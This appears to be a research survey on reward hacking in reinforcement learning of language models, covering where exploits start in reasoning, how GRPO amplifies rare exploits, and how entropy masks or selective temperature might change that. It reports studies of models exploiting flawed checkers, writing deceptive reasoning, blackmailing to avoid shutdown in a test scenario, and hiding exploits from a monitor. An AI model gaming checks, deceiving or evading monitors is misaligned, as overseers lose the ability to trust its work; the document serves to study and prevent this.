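The words a model uses do not measure its entropy. A model may begin an exploit at a very uncertain token without using the word "cheat", or write "let's bypass the check" after a nearly certain one. A missing word also does not prove that an exploit was accidental. One exploit consists of adding a particular string to the code as a comment, and a model that takes the hint for part of the specification will add the string in good faith. Two of the ten tested types, hard-coded answers and very slow code, often came from poor programming, and EleutherAI left them out of its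 main analyses. If the word search included them, they would account for some of the apparent accidents. The first row is based on four exploits, only one of which contained a relevant word.

Some exploits in reinforcement learning also appear to be accidental. In EleutherAI's earlier runs with Qwen 3 models, many apparent hacks were buggy programs from genuine attempts at the task, and the reasoning behind them contained no decision to cheat. They passed because the flawed checker had too few tests.

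Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how exploits changed from accidental to deliberate during GRPO training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems, using a test program with three flaws that they didn't tell the model about. One flaw let the model return an object that registers as equal to whatever the test compares it with. In an example from step 40, the model proposes such an object and describes it as "ensuring equality with the target". By step 140, it writes that the object doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests.

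At regular points in training, the team also showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. At about step 103, the model began to explain how exploits worked. Frequent hacking, which the team defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. On a fixed set of exploits, the model defended the code as correct in 82% of responses at step 40 and 14% at step 200. The share of responses in which it admitted the code was wrong rose from 11% to 74% over the same period.

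Despite the apparent difference in order, both this study and EleutherAI's fit a sequence in which the model first stumbles on exploits, then learns to recognize them, and then uses them often. In this study, understanding came 60 steps before frequent hacking, but the step-40 example shows that an exploit can appear earlier, without the model recognizing it as one. The questions may also have prompted an understanding that the model didn't use when writing its own solutions. About a third of the exploit recognition they elicited was missing from the model's ordinary reasoning.

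### Exploits without any sign in the text

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied exploits whose reasoning looks like normal work. They trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on math problems that had one of two loopholes. Either the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as a problem ID, or the checker accepted any negative number.

Their detection method, TRACE, measures how much of its reasoning the model needs to earn the reward. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces an immediate answer each time, and plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning completed. The earlier the model can earn the reward, the larger the area under this curve. In one example, a question about triangles formed by the corners of a cube, the model reaches a wrong intermediate result, seems to correct it, and ends with 24, the number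 in the problem ID. When the team cut the reasoning short, the model could already answer 24.

The team identified exploits by putting a wrong answer in the prompt and checking whether the model then failed. On math problems with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1, while a much larger language model that read the reasoning reached about 0.7. F1 penalizes both missed exploits and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

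TRACE shows that the rewarded answer is available early, but not that the model has chosen it by then. The leaked answer stays in the prompt wherever the reasoning is cut off, so a model forced to answer can copy it even if it would have gone on to solve the problem honestly. The wrong-answer test shows that the model relied on the leak, but it doesn't identify the token where that reliance began.

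The negative-number loophole is a clearer case of an exploit that begins in the answer. The model learned to reason as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so that 115,200 became −115,200. Its reasoning showed no choice between strategies. When forced to answer early, the model also gave consistently negative answers, which suggests a habit rather than a decision reached during the reasoning. The model probably writes the minus sign with near certainty, which would make it a low-entropy token, but the team didn't report its entropy.

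Exploits that take more work seem to be more visible in the reasoning. A model usually has to plan how to inspect a checker's memory, for example, but it can use a one-token trick without discussing it. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues gave the leaked answer as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to work it out in the text, where a monitor could catch it. The more complicated exploits in EleutherAI's experiments also tended to appear later in training, when more of the traces mentioned the exploit.

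The written reasoning can even contradict the exploit. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on a flawed reward wrote up to three times the word limit, while their reasoning was mainly about staying within it. In some other runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases as short as "Output code".

These results raise the possibility that the model settles on an action before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations and could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Changing the activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning then often justified the new decision.

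But not every model works this way. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model had to decide whether to intervene in a situation or stay silent. Until near the end of the reasoning, a classifier did little better than one that saw only the text, but then its accuracy rose sharply. Neither study involved exploits. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises the possibility that such a classifier detects only what the model is about to write. Just before a reasoning model first mentioned an answer option other than its final one, a classifier identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. One of the experiment's controls failed, so it gives a reason for caution about these classifiers but doesn't establish the point.

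*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) came closer to locating exploits. It trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking from those of models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The hacking signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. In EleutherAI's study, too, a gpt-oss donor often mentioned the exploit within its first four words, while Qwen donors generally took until halfway or later. The timing therefore probably differs between model families. However, the classifiers learned to recognize which training a model had received, so a peak in the signal may not mark a decision.

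*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a guessing game in which the model supposedly picks a secret number. If every run uses temperature 0 until the player asks for the number, all the runs are in the same internal state up to that point. If they then reveal different numbers at a higher temperature, the difference came from random sampling, not from an earlier secret choice. Similarly, if some rollouts for a prompt exploit the check and others don't, the difference must have entered through the sampled tokens, even if none of those tokens looks like a decision.

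### Why training records cannot identify exploits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the token probabilities a training run already stores are not enough by themselves to identify exploits. Their training record contains the prompts, responses, rewards, parameters, token probabilities and gradients, but its only information about correctness is the checker's verdict. They assume that the checker accepts every correct response and may also accept wrong ones.

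The proof compares a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are exploits. Training never uses the true labels, so the record has the same probability distribution in both. Any alarm based on the record alone is therefore equally likely to go off whether or not there are exploits. The program that returns 2, 11 and 29 on the three tested inputs, for example, would be correct if the developers had wanted only those three values, and every probability and gradient in the run would be the same.

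Moya and colleagues also show that knowing exploits exist isn't enough to tell which accepted responses are correct. For any accepted response, a rule that uses only the record to label it correct or incorrect will be wrong at least half the time under some definition of correctness that fits the checker's verdicts.

The result covers every definition that fits, including absurd ones. A secure checker like EleutherAI's has information that the record lacks, and so does a person who reads the program and knows what a prime number is. Exploits could therefore still tend to start at tokens with a particular entropy. But the proof implies that researchers can discover such a pattern only after someone has labeled the exploits by other means, and that they can't assume it will hold for new kinds of exploits.

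### Resampling other kinds of misbehavior

Several groups have used resampling to study misbehavior, mostly deception and blackmail.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence. Because models often repeat an idea after an experimenter removes it, the team kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, and then compared the outcomes. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email about the employee's affair, affected the outcome most. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, although a reader might take them for the motive.

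The same team found a different pattern when the model's response didn't mention what had influenced it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and selected 40 responses, one per question, that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer portions of each response into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. "Wait", a typical high-entropy token, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. So the hint seems to have changed the reasoning in many small ways, some of them at likely forks, such as whether to stop and reconsider.

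The experiments measure different things, so this result need not conflict with the early answers found with TRACE. TRACE leaves the leaked answer in the prompt, while Macar and colleagues removed the hint to isolate the effect of the written reasoning. Their models also had not been trained with rewards for following hints. An exploit may therefore be available from the prompt immediately, while the written reasoning moves toward it gradually.

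The largest study of this kind, *The Point of No Return*, covers about 100,000 responses. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five situations where deception is advantageous, such as selling a defective car, and sampled 50 continuations from selected sentences. They looked for single sentences that raised the chance of deception by more than 30 percentage points. Between 16% and 58% of deceptive responses contained one, depending on the model, and on average the first came 57% to 67% of the way through.

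In the remaining deceptive responses, the method found no single sentence with such a large effect. The share without a sharp turn may be even higher in ordinary use, because the team kept only situations in which the model was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, and there is no turning point to find where the model always deceives. Predictions of turning points in a new situation scored between 0.47 and 0.54 when based on vocabulary, where 0.5 is chance, and up to 0.73 when based on how the model's attention shifted between sentences. The poor results for vocabulary are another reason not to treat EleutherAI's word counts as showing where decisions occur.

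Only one of these resampling experiments was about reward hacking. In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models play tic-tac-toe on a large board against a strong opponent. The models could spend points on a hint or tamper with the game. The team resampled from the points before and after each action in four games played by OpenAI's o3. In the games that ended in hacking, the most influential action was an attempt to read the opponent's source code. The attempt returned only an error message, but hacking became more likely after it.

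That looks like a fork in action that comes well before the exploit. It may also have resulted from a fork in strategy in the reasoning just before the action, where a summary mentions wanting to avoid hints to maximize the score. The researchers had only summaries of the reasoning and couldn't resample within an action, so they couldn't tell which fork was responsible. The evidence also comes from only four games, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

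### The missing measurement

A direct test would start with an RLVR run that has a known loophole and a secure checker to label the exploits. For each exploit, researchers would resample from successive positions in the response to find where the probability of the exploit jumps, then record the token entropy there under the version of the model that wrote the response. They would compare this with the entropy at other positions in the same response and at turning points in honest solutions to the same problem. They would need to resample at finer intervals than whole sentences, because a sentence can contain both very uncertain and very confident tokens.

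The amount of sampling seems manageable. Merrill and Srivastava tested about 15 positions per response with 50 continuations each, or roughly 750 continuations. Testing every token of a 20-token sentence the same way would add 1,000. A harder problem is that exploits are rare at first. If an exploit has a 0.45% chance, 50 continuations will contain none about 80% of the time. The test could detect a jump from nearly zero to 50%, but not a series of small steps that each double a tiny chance.

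The three accounts predict different results. If exploits are visible choices, the probability of an exploit should jump at an uncertain token where the reasoning changes strategy. If they are accidents, it should jump in the code or in an ordinary step of the solution, with no earlier change of strategy. If the model is committed from the start, the probability should be high before the first token and hardly change.

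The timing of the measurement would also matter, because entropy at a fork changes as an exploit becomes more common. Suppose a model chooses at a single token between only two options, an honest method and an exploit. When the exploit has a 0.45% chance, the entropy is 0.029 nats, far below the 0.672 cut-off for the top fifth of tokens in Qwen3-8B. Entropy exceeds that cut-off only while the exploit's chance is between about 40% and 60%, and falls to 0.2 nats by 95%. The same token would therefore count as a forking token while the exploit is spreading, but not when it is new or well established. Real positions offer more than two options, so a rare exploit could also begin at a token that is uncertain for unrelated reasons, such as a choice between several honest methods.

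## How rare exploits are found and amplified in training

An exploit becomes common in two stages. During discovery, the model happens to write a response that fools the check. During amplification, training updates make similar responses more likely. Forking tokens can affect reward hacking only through these two stages. Random sampling at these tokens may influence how often an exploit appears, and updates at the same positions may influence how quickly it becomes common.

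### The chance of finding an exploit

Suppose each rollout has a probability p of containing an exploit. The chance that at least one of G rollouts contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

If the probability p that a rollout contains the exploit is 0.16%, a group of 16 rollouts for one prompt has about a 2.5% chance of containing it at least once, and a group of 64 has about a 10% chance. A training step with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt produces 256 rollouts, so the exploit should appear in about 34% of steps.

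Discovery is therefore a serious obstacle only for much rarer exploits. An exploit that appears once in a million responses has about a 10% chance of appearing even once in 400 such steps. This calculation assumes the exploit is equally likely on every prompt, but an exploit with the same average rate could be fairly common on a few prompts and almost absent from the rest.

### How a single success spreads

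Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the advantage that GRPO gives to a response that passes a pass-or-fail check. If a share s of the responses pass, each of them gets

√((1 − s) / s)

A lone success gets an advantage of 3.87 in a group of 16 rollouts and 7.94 in a group of 64. GRPO averages over the group, so the lone success has about half as much weight in the larger group (7.94/64 against 3.87/16). But the larger group is almost four times as likely to contain the exploit, which occurs in 0.16% of rollouts. On a problem where all other attempts fail, using 64 rollouts instead of 16 therefore roughly doubles the expected push toward the exploit in each step.

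Mroueh also proved that GRPO makes passing responses more likely than they were at the start, as long as they had some chance to begin with. The proof leaves out clipping and includes a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the starting model. If the model reached the exact optimum in every round, its odds of passing would be the starting model's odds multiplied by

exp( 1 / (β √(s(1 − s) + ε)) )

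where s is the pass rate before the round and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This factor is always greater than 1. Since the check accepts exploits, they benefit too.

But this result can't explain why exploits take over. The optimum multiplies the probability of every passing response to a prompt by the same factor, so the ratio of exploits to honest solutions stays the same as in the starting model. If the starting model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and exploits the check 0.16% of the time, exploits always make up less than 1% of passing responses.

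The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. An honest solution helps mainly with similar problems, while a trick that disables the tests works on every problem, so success on one problem can reinforce the trick on all the others. The trick is also the only response that passes on problems the model can't solve. If this is why exploits take over, they should spread faster when honest attempts succeed less often.

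### Rewards for a planted word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested how an exploit's starting frequency affects its spread. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest, in runs of 100 steps with 128 responses per step. In each run, the reward favored a different word that the prompt never mentioned.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses with the word before training | Steps until half the responses contained it |
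|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no starting frequency is low enough to be safe, because rare words followed the same curve as common ones, but later. The run for "Tuesday" supports this for starting frequencies down to about 0.16%, but not for exploits a thousand times rarer, which a run of 12,800 responses would probably never sample.

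The starting frequencies are also rough. All six are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company measured them on 640 responses and saw "Tuesday" once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. The company says starting frequency has a weaker effect below 1%, but its figures mostly show the opposite. "Midnight" is a fifth as common as "forgotten" and took only 7 more steps, while "ocean" is about a third as common as "midnight" and took 26 more.

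Other runs gave a hidden reward for using the word "silver" in a writing task with explicit rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The total reward was a weighted average of this hidden reward and the score for following the rules.

| What the visible reward required | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule, with no partial credit | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
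| Only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Every rule, with partial credit | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven rules, with partial credit | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the model couldn't improve its visible reward, either because the rules were too hard or because it already satisfied them. Group-relative advantages can explain this. If all the responses to a prompt get the same visible reward, only the hidden word makes their total rewards differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so one response with "silver" among 16 would then get the full advantage of 3.87, however little weight the word had in the reward. When the visible reward varies, it increases the standard deviation, and the word has less effect on the advantage.

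A rule against the letter "v" made "silver" take over faster, even though the word breaks the rule. Prime Intellect suggests that the rule limited how high the visible reward could go, so using the word soon became the easiest remaining way to gain reward.

The company also found that the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of the takeover, when about half the responses contained the word. This is expected because the variance of a yes-or-no reward with frequency p is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. The peak therefore marks the takeover but gives no advance warning. The word's rise in frequency from near zero to 50%, which took roughly 20 steps, would be a more useful warning.

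Prime Intellect sells hosted training, and its post invites readers to run similar experiments on its service, so the company has an interest in presenting small, cheap runs as informative. The post gives only one result for each setting. A working exploit in code may also need dozens of correct tokens in a row, which is much harder than writing a single word.

### Takeovers in programming tasks

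In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied a more realistic exploit. They collected 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters that answered without a chain of thought. In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show its code. If the model wrote its own function with that name, the checker ran the model's version, so a function that tested nothing earned the full reward.

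The share of exploits before training did not determine hacking onset, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contained an exploit. Some models that hacked more often at the start took much longer to reach onset than models that hacked less. Onset also varied between runs that started from the same model, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per prompt. Raising that number from 16 to 32 or 64 tended to make onset earlier, as expected from the calculation for the 0.16% exploit. But each step then used two or four times as many rollouts, so reaching onset in fewer steps did not necessarily take fewer rollouts in total.

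To predict onset without running the training, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that ignores the model's text and parameters. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities, compares their rewards within each problem as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities roughly as follows:

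new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Here α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes of the whole batch, so an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. The working version applies the update to logits and smooths it over time. The team fitted α and β to a few real runs, then simulated each new training setup many times to get a range of onsets.

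After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, the team predicted the median onset for the larger one under eight training setups, with an average error of 11.3%. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the setups was 0.85. One setup had zero error, presumably because few of its runs reached onset before training ended, and without it the average error is 12.9%. For comparison, using five real runs to predict the median of five others that differed only in random seed gave an error of 23.5%, so onset evidently depends a lot on chance.

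A smaller set of runs used a checker that ran only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, wrong programs that happened to pass these tests were relatively common and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. This fits the idea that an exploit spreads when it works on many problems, because a particular bug helps with only one problem, while hard-coding works wherever the prompt shows the tests.

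Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, directly tested the effect of problem difficulty. They trained Qwen3-4B with the run_tests() loophole, again without a chain of thought, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. They counted a run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct responses or the responses degenerated. On problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time, every run without a monitor was hacked. On an easier set, which the model initially solved 49% of the time, 60% were hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented hacking in some runs, not just delayed it.

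Deng and colleagues found that reward hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than under many other orders. They suggest that an easy-first order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct responses to them are too rare to compete with exploits. Four orders that they chose with the simulator delayed the onset of reward hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four simpler orders.

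In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model hacked the reward and failed to learn the task, so they switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could earn the reward by doing the task from the start. They also added strict checks against exploits, so ability alone doesn't explain the larger model's success.

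Developers can also try to block amplification by penalizing exploits that a monitor detects. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random. It reduced the average reward for an exploit to 0.8, below the roughly 1.25 for an honest attempt. Real monitors with similar accuracy worked less well because their errors followed patterns that the model could learn. When a language model acted as the monitor, training raised the share of exploits with an explanation after the code from 5% to 29%, and the monitor was slightly worse at catching these exploits.

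### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

Exploits don't always come to dominate training. In the reinforcement learning runs that EleutherAI abandoned, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that training before reinforcement learning can make exploits much easier to discover. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Without that earlier training, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

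The team then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of them were exploits, which o4-mini had written without any instruction to cheat. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked, but several began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the team removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the few exploits in the data caused that model's later hacking.

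More exploit examples also made hacking start sooner. In a separate test on three smaller models, the team fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. The models trained on the 5% mixture were the slowest to begin hacking. One model eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every mixture, so the share of exploits affected only how quickly it got there. The other two also ended with less hacking when trained on the 5% mixture.

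The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. In the example traces, both models used the exploit only after several honest attempts at the puzzle had failed.

Khalifa and colleagues also measured how the trained models' behavior depended on temperature. The fine-tuned 7B model hacked 96.3% of the time with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and 85.0% of the time at temperature 1. For the 3B model, the rates were 60.7% and 60.0%. They interpret the difference as a sign that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning had concentrated the 7B model's probability on a single routine, which random sampling sometimes disrupts. The lower rate at temperature 1 doesn't necessarily mean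 more honest solutions, because some responses may have failed altogether. Because the experiment varied temperature only after training, it doesn't show how temperature affects the discovery or amplification of hacks.

### What models learn before hacking is common

Beigi and colleagues found that a model's knowledge of the flawed tests can be an early sign that exploits will come to dominate its solutions. When they questioned their Qwen2.5-Coder model about a fixed set of solutions, it began to distinguish correct code from incorrect code at about training step 27 and to predict what the tests would accept at about step 47. Both abilities appeared well before the model could explain the exploits or used them often.

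A score combining these abilities measured the share of known exploits for which the model recognized that the code was wrong, that the tests would accept it, and why. The score predicted later hacking that the current rate of exploits did not. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of responses were exploits, the hacking rate twenty steps later was about 5% for those with the lowest scores and 37% for those with the highest.

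The knowledge also remained after the hacking had mostly stopped. At about step 180, when 40% of responses were exploits, the team continued training a copy of the model with a complete set of tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score hardly changed. After 80 steps, the team brought back the flawed tests. Hacking then took 22 steps to return to 25%, compared with 164 steps to reach it in the original run.

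Beigi and colleagues take the rapid return as a sign that the model had kept its understanding of the exploits. It may be explained partly, and more simply, by the exploits still present in the rollouts. At a rate of 3%, a group of 16 rollouts has a 39% chance of containing at least one, so the model didn't need to discover them again.

When they instead fixed two of the three flaws in the tests, hacking shifted to the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of exploits. The model got better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. So the model seems to have learned more than a fixed piece of code, although the experiment included only three known flaws.

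### Which tokens carry the change

None of these studies identified the tokens whose probabilities changed as an exploit spread. Deng and colleagues gave each response one of three labels, and Khalifa and colleagues counted exploits per response. Beigi and colleagues measured internal activations at the end of a prompt about a finished solution, rather than while the model was writing a solution. In the experiments with run_tests(), the models wrote no chain of thought, so an exploit could begin only in the answer.

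Prime Intellect's results hint that training can amplify choices made well before the exploit. Training on "Tuesday" also made "iron" more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The company thinks the model switched to a kind of story in which a day of the week fits. Training on "copper", which already suits a forest story, barely affected other words.

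An exploit's starting rate is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it requires. A rate of 0.16% could come from a single token, or from four choices in a row with a probability of 20% each. If every position offers only two options, the single token has an entropy of 0.012 nats, while each of the four choices has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Under the usual clipping limit, each token's probability can rise by about a fifth in one round, so the single-token exploit could reach 0.19% while the four-choice exploit could reach 0.33%. Exploits with the same starting rate could therefore spread at very different speeds, which may be one reason the starting rate alone doesn't predict the onset of reward hacking.

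## What changing temperature or updates at forking tokens would do to exploits

No published experiment appears to have combined a planted loophole with an entropy mask, or with a temperature that changes only at forking tokens. A calculation can still show what these changes would do under simple assumptions, and experiments with similar changes give some idea of how far to trust the calculation.

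### Two exploits with the same starting rate

This example uses invented numbers and the same two kinds of exploit as before, each appearing in 0.16% of rollouts. The one-token exploit depends on a token the model almost never writes, such as the start of an unusual command. One other token has all the remaining probability, so the entropy at that position is close to zero.

In the four-choice exploit, the model faces four separate choices, each with three options that have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The exploit needs the 20% option every time, and the chance of that is 0.2⁴, which is also 0.16%. Each choice has an entropy of 1.03 nats, well above the cut-off of 0.672 for the top fifth of tokens in Qwen3-8B. With only two options, split 20/80, the entropy would fall below the cut-off.

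Now suppose that the software raises the temperature to 1.5 wherever the entropy exceeds the cut-off and leaves it at 1 everywhere else. An option with probability p then has the new probability

p^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. The three options change from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 44%, 32% and 24%. Four choices at 24% give a rate of 0.34%, roughly double the original. The one-token exploit stays at 0.16%, because its position is below the cut-off.

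| Sampling temperature | One-token exploit | Four-choice exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 0.7 at high-entropy tokens, 1 elsewhere | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| 1.2 at high-entropy tokens, 1 elsewhere | 0.16% | 0.23% |
| 1.5 at high-entropy tokens, 1 elsewhere | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| 1.5 everywhere | 1.35% | 0.34% |

Raising the temperature at every token would instead favor the one-token exploit, making its crucial token more than eight times as likely. But it would also cause errors at thousands of other positions where the model is confident, so many of those rollouts would probably fail before they could exploit the check.

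Doubling the rate of a 0.16% exploit makes little practical difference to how soon training finds it. With 256 rollouts per training step, the chance of seeing the exploit in a given step rises from 34% to 58%, so the average wait falls from about three steps to just under two. The effect is much larger for an exploit that needs eight such choices, which appears about once in 390,000 rollouts before the change. The chance of finding it within 400 steps rises from 23% to 69%. An honest strategy that needs eight uncommon choices would benefit just as much.

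The effect reverses for likely choices. If an exploit requires choosing the 50% option four times, its rate falls from 6.3% to 3.9% at the higher temperature. Selective temperature could therefore help a model discover an exploit early in training, then make it less frequent once the model prefers it. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' finding that their fine-tuned 7B model hacked more often when it always chose the most probable token.

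### What a mask would do to them

Masking affects amplification instead. If the one-token exploit passes the check, a mask that keeps only the top 20% of tokens by entropy drops the update on its crucial token, however large the advantage. The same mask keeps the updates on all four choices in the other exploit. A mask that keeps only the bottom 80% does the opposite.

Even without a mask, the four-choice exploit should spread faster. Based on the squared gradient sizes from the softmax, a small update raises the log-probability of the rare token by 1.99 units and that of each 20% option by 0.98. The four choices together gain 3.92 units, about twice the rare token's gain. This calculation treats each position as if it had its own logits.

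Clipping widens the gap between the one-token and four-choice exploits, and clip-higher's looser limit widens it further. If each token's probability rises to that limit, the one-token exploit reaches 0.20% in a round and the four-choice exploit reaches 0.43%. The limit has no effect if each batch is used for only one update, because no token's probability has changed yet when the software computes the gradient.

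In this example, raising the temperature at forking tokens and restricting updates to those tokens both favor the four-choice exploit. A developer who did both might see fewer exploits that start with a rare token and more that combine several ordinary-looking choices.

### Where the example could fail

The most important assumption is that the rare token occurs where the model is confident about the next token. It could instead be an unlikely fourth option where the model is choosing between several honest methods. With probabilities of 50%, 30%, 19.84% and 0.16%, the entropy is 1.04 nats. Raising the temperature to 1.5 there increases the rare option's probability sixfold, to 0.96%, and the mask keeps the update at that position. The one-token exploit would then benefit more from selective temperature than the four-choice exploit does. Nobody has measured which kind of position is more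 typical.

The example also assumes that the rest of the response works equally well at any temperature. The higher temperature applies to every token in the top fifth by entropy, or about 2,000 tokens in a 10,000-token response. If this halved the chance that the rest of the exploit runs correctly, the probability of the four-choice exploit would fall back to about 0.17%.

The fixed cut-off is another simplification. A mask usually ranks all the tokens in a batch together, so it can remove every token of a short, confident response. If exploits are shorter and more confident than honest attempts, this could remove most of the updates on both exploits. Ranking within each response would keep a fifth of the tokens in every exploit.

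The probabilities of tokens masked out of the update can still change, because all positions share parameters. Training also continues to update uncertain tokens later in the response, which could make the exploit more reliable once it has begun.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that shared parameters can affect how much a model hacks. Its experiments used 64 prompts and a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. The researchers varied how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the checker's rate of false acceptance fixed. Hacking increased as more prompts shared a wrong answer, in three training setups and at every learning rate at which training converged. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. The experiments tested sharing between prompts, not between masked and unmasked tokens, but those tokens also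 share parameters. A mask could therefore slow an exploit's spread without stopping it.

A mask can also affect discovery. It kept entropy high in Wang and colleagues' math experiments. If it does the same with an exploitable reward, the model will keep sampling a wider range of choices later in training, even at the same temperature.

### Selective temperature and masks in actual training

Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, used a higher temperature at uncertain tokens during training on math. They set the entropy cut-off for uncertain tokens from the entropies of recently generated tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 23.5% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 18.0% for ordinary DAPO at temperature 1, and 11.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 9.9%.

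But more randomness at forks during training lowered the finished model's chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem at least once in 256 attempts from 51.7% to 40.5%. On AIME 2024, that chance hardly changed. These results describe the model after training, so they don't contradict the calculation about discovery. They do show that searching more widely during training can leave the model with a narrower range of successful answers, perhaps because training reinforces whatever the search finds first.

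In another experiment, Zhuang and colleagues added selective temperature to a method that already treats uncertain and confident tokens differently. They used a temperature of 1.2 for the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy and 1.0 for the rest. Test accuracy was competitive for about 100 steps and then dropped sharply, while the training reward continued to match the run at temperature 1. An exploit would produce the same pattern, but the team calls the problem degeneration and doesn't report an exploit. Using 1.2 for half of the tokens and 1.0 for the other half restored the accuracy.

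*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a second policy to choose the temperature for every token based on the language model's internal state. This policy maximizes the same reward as the language model, so if the check can be exploited, it would learn to favor temperatures that lead to exploits as readily as those that lead to correct answers. A fixed rule based on entropy doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the reward.

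*SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test of a mask with an exploitable reward. The team trained models on problems without an answer key, treating the most common answer among eight responses as correct. A model can earn this reward by giving the same answer repeatedly, even if that answer is wrong. When the team trained on all tokens, the reward kept rising while the responses became shorter and accuracy eventually fell.

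| Training with the majority-vote reward | MathVision | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 22.73 | 26.67 | 56.63 | 35.34 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 25.12 | 26.67 | 59.03 | 36.94 |
| Cut-off set for each response | 25.49 | 30.00 | 60.24 | 38.58 |
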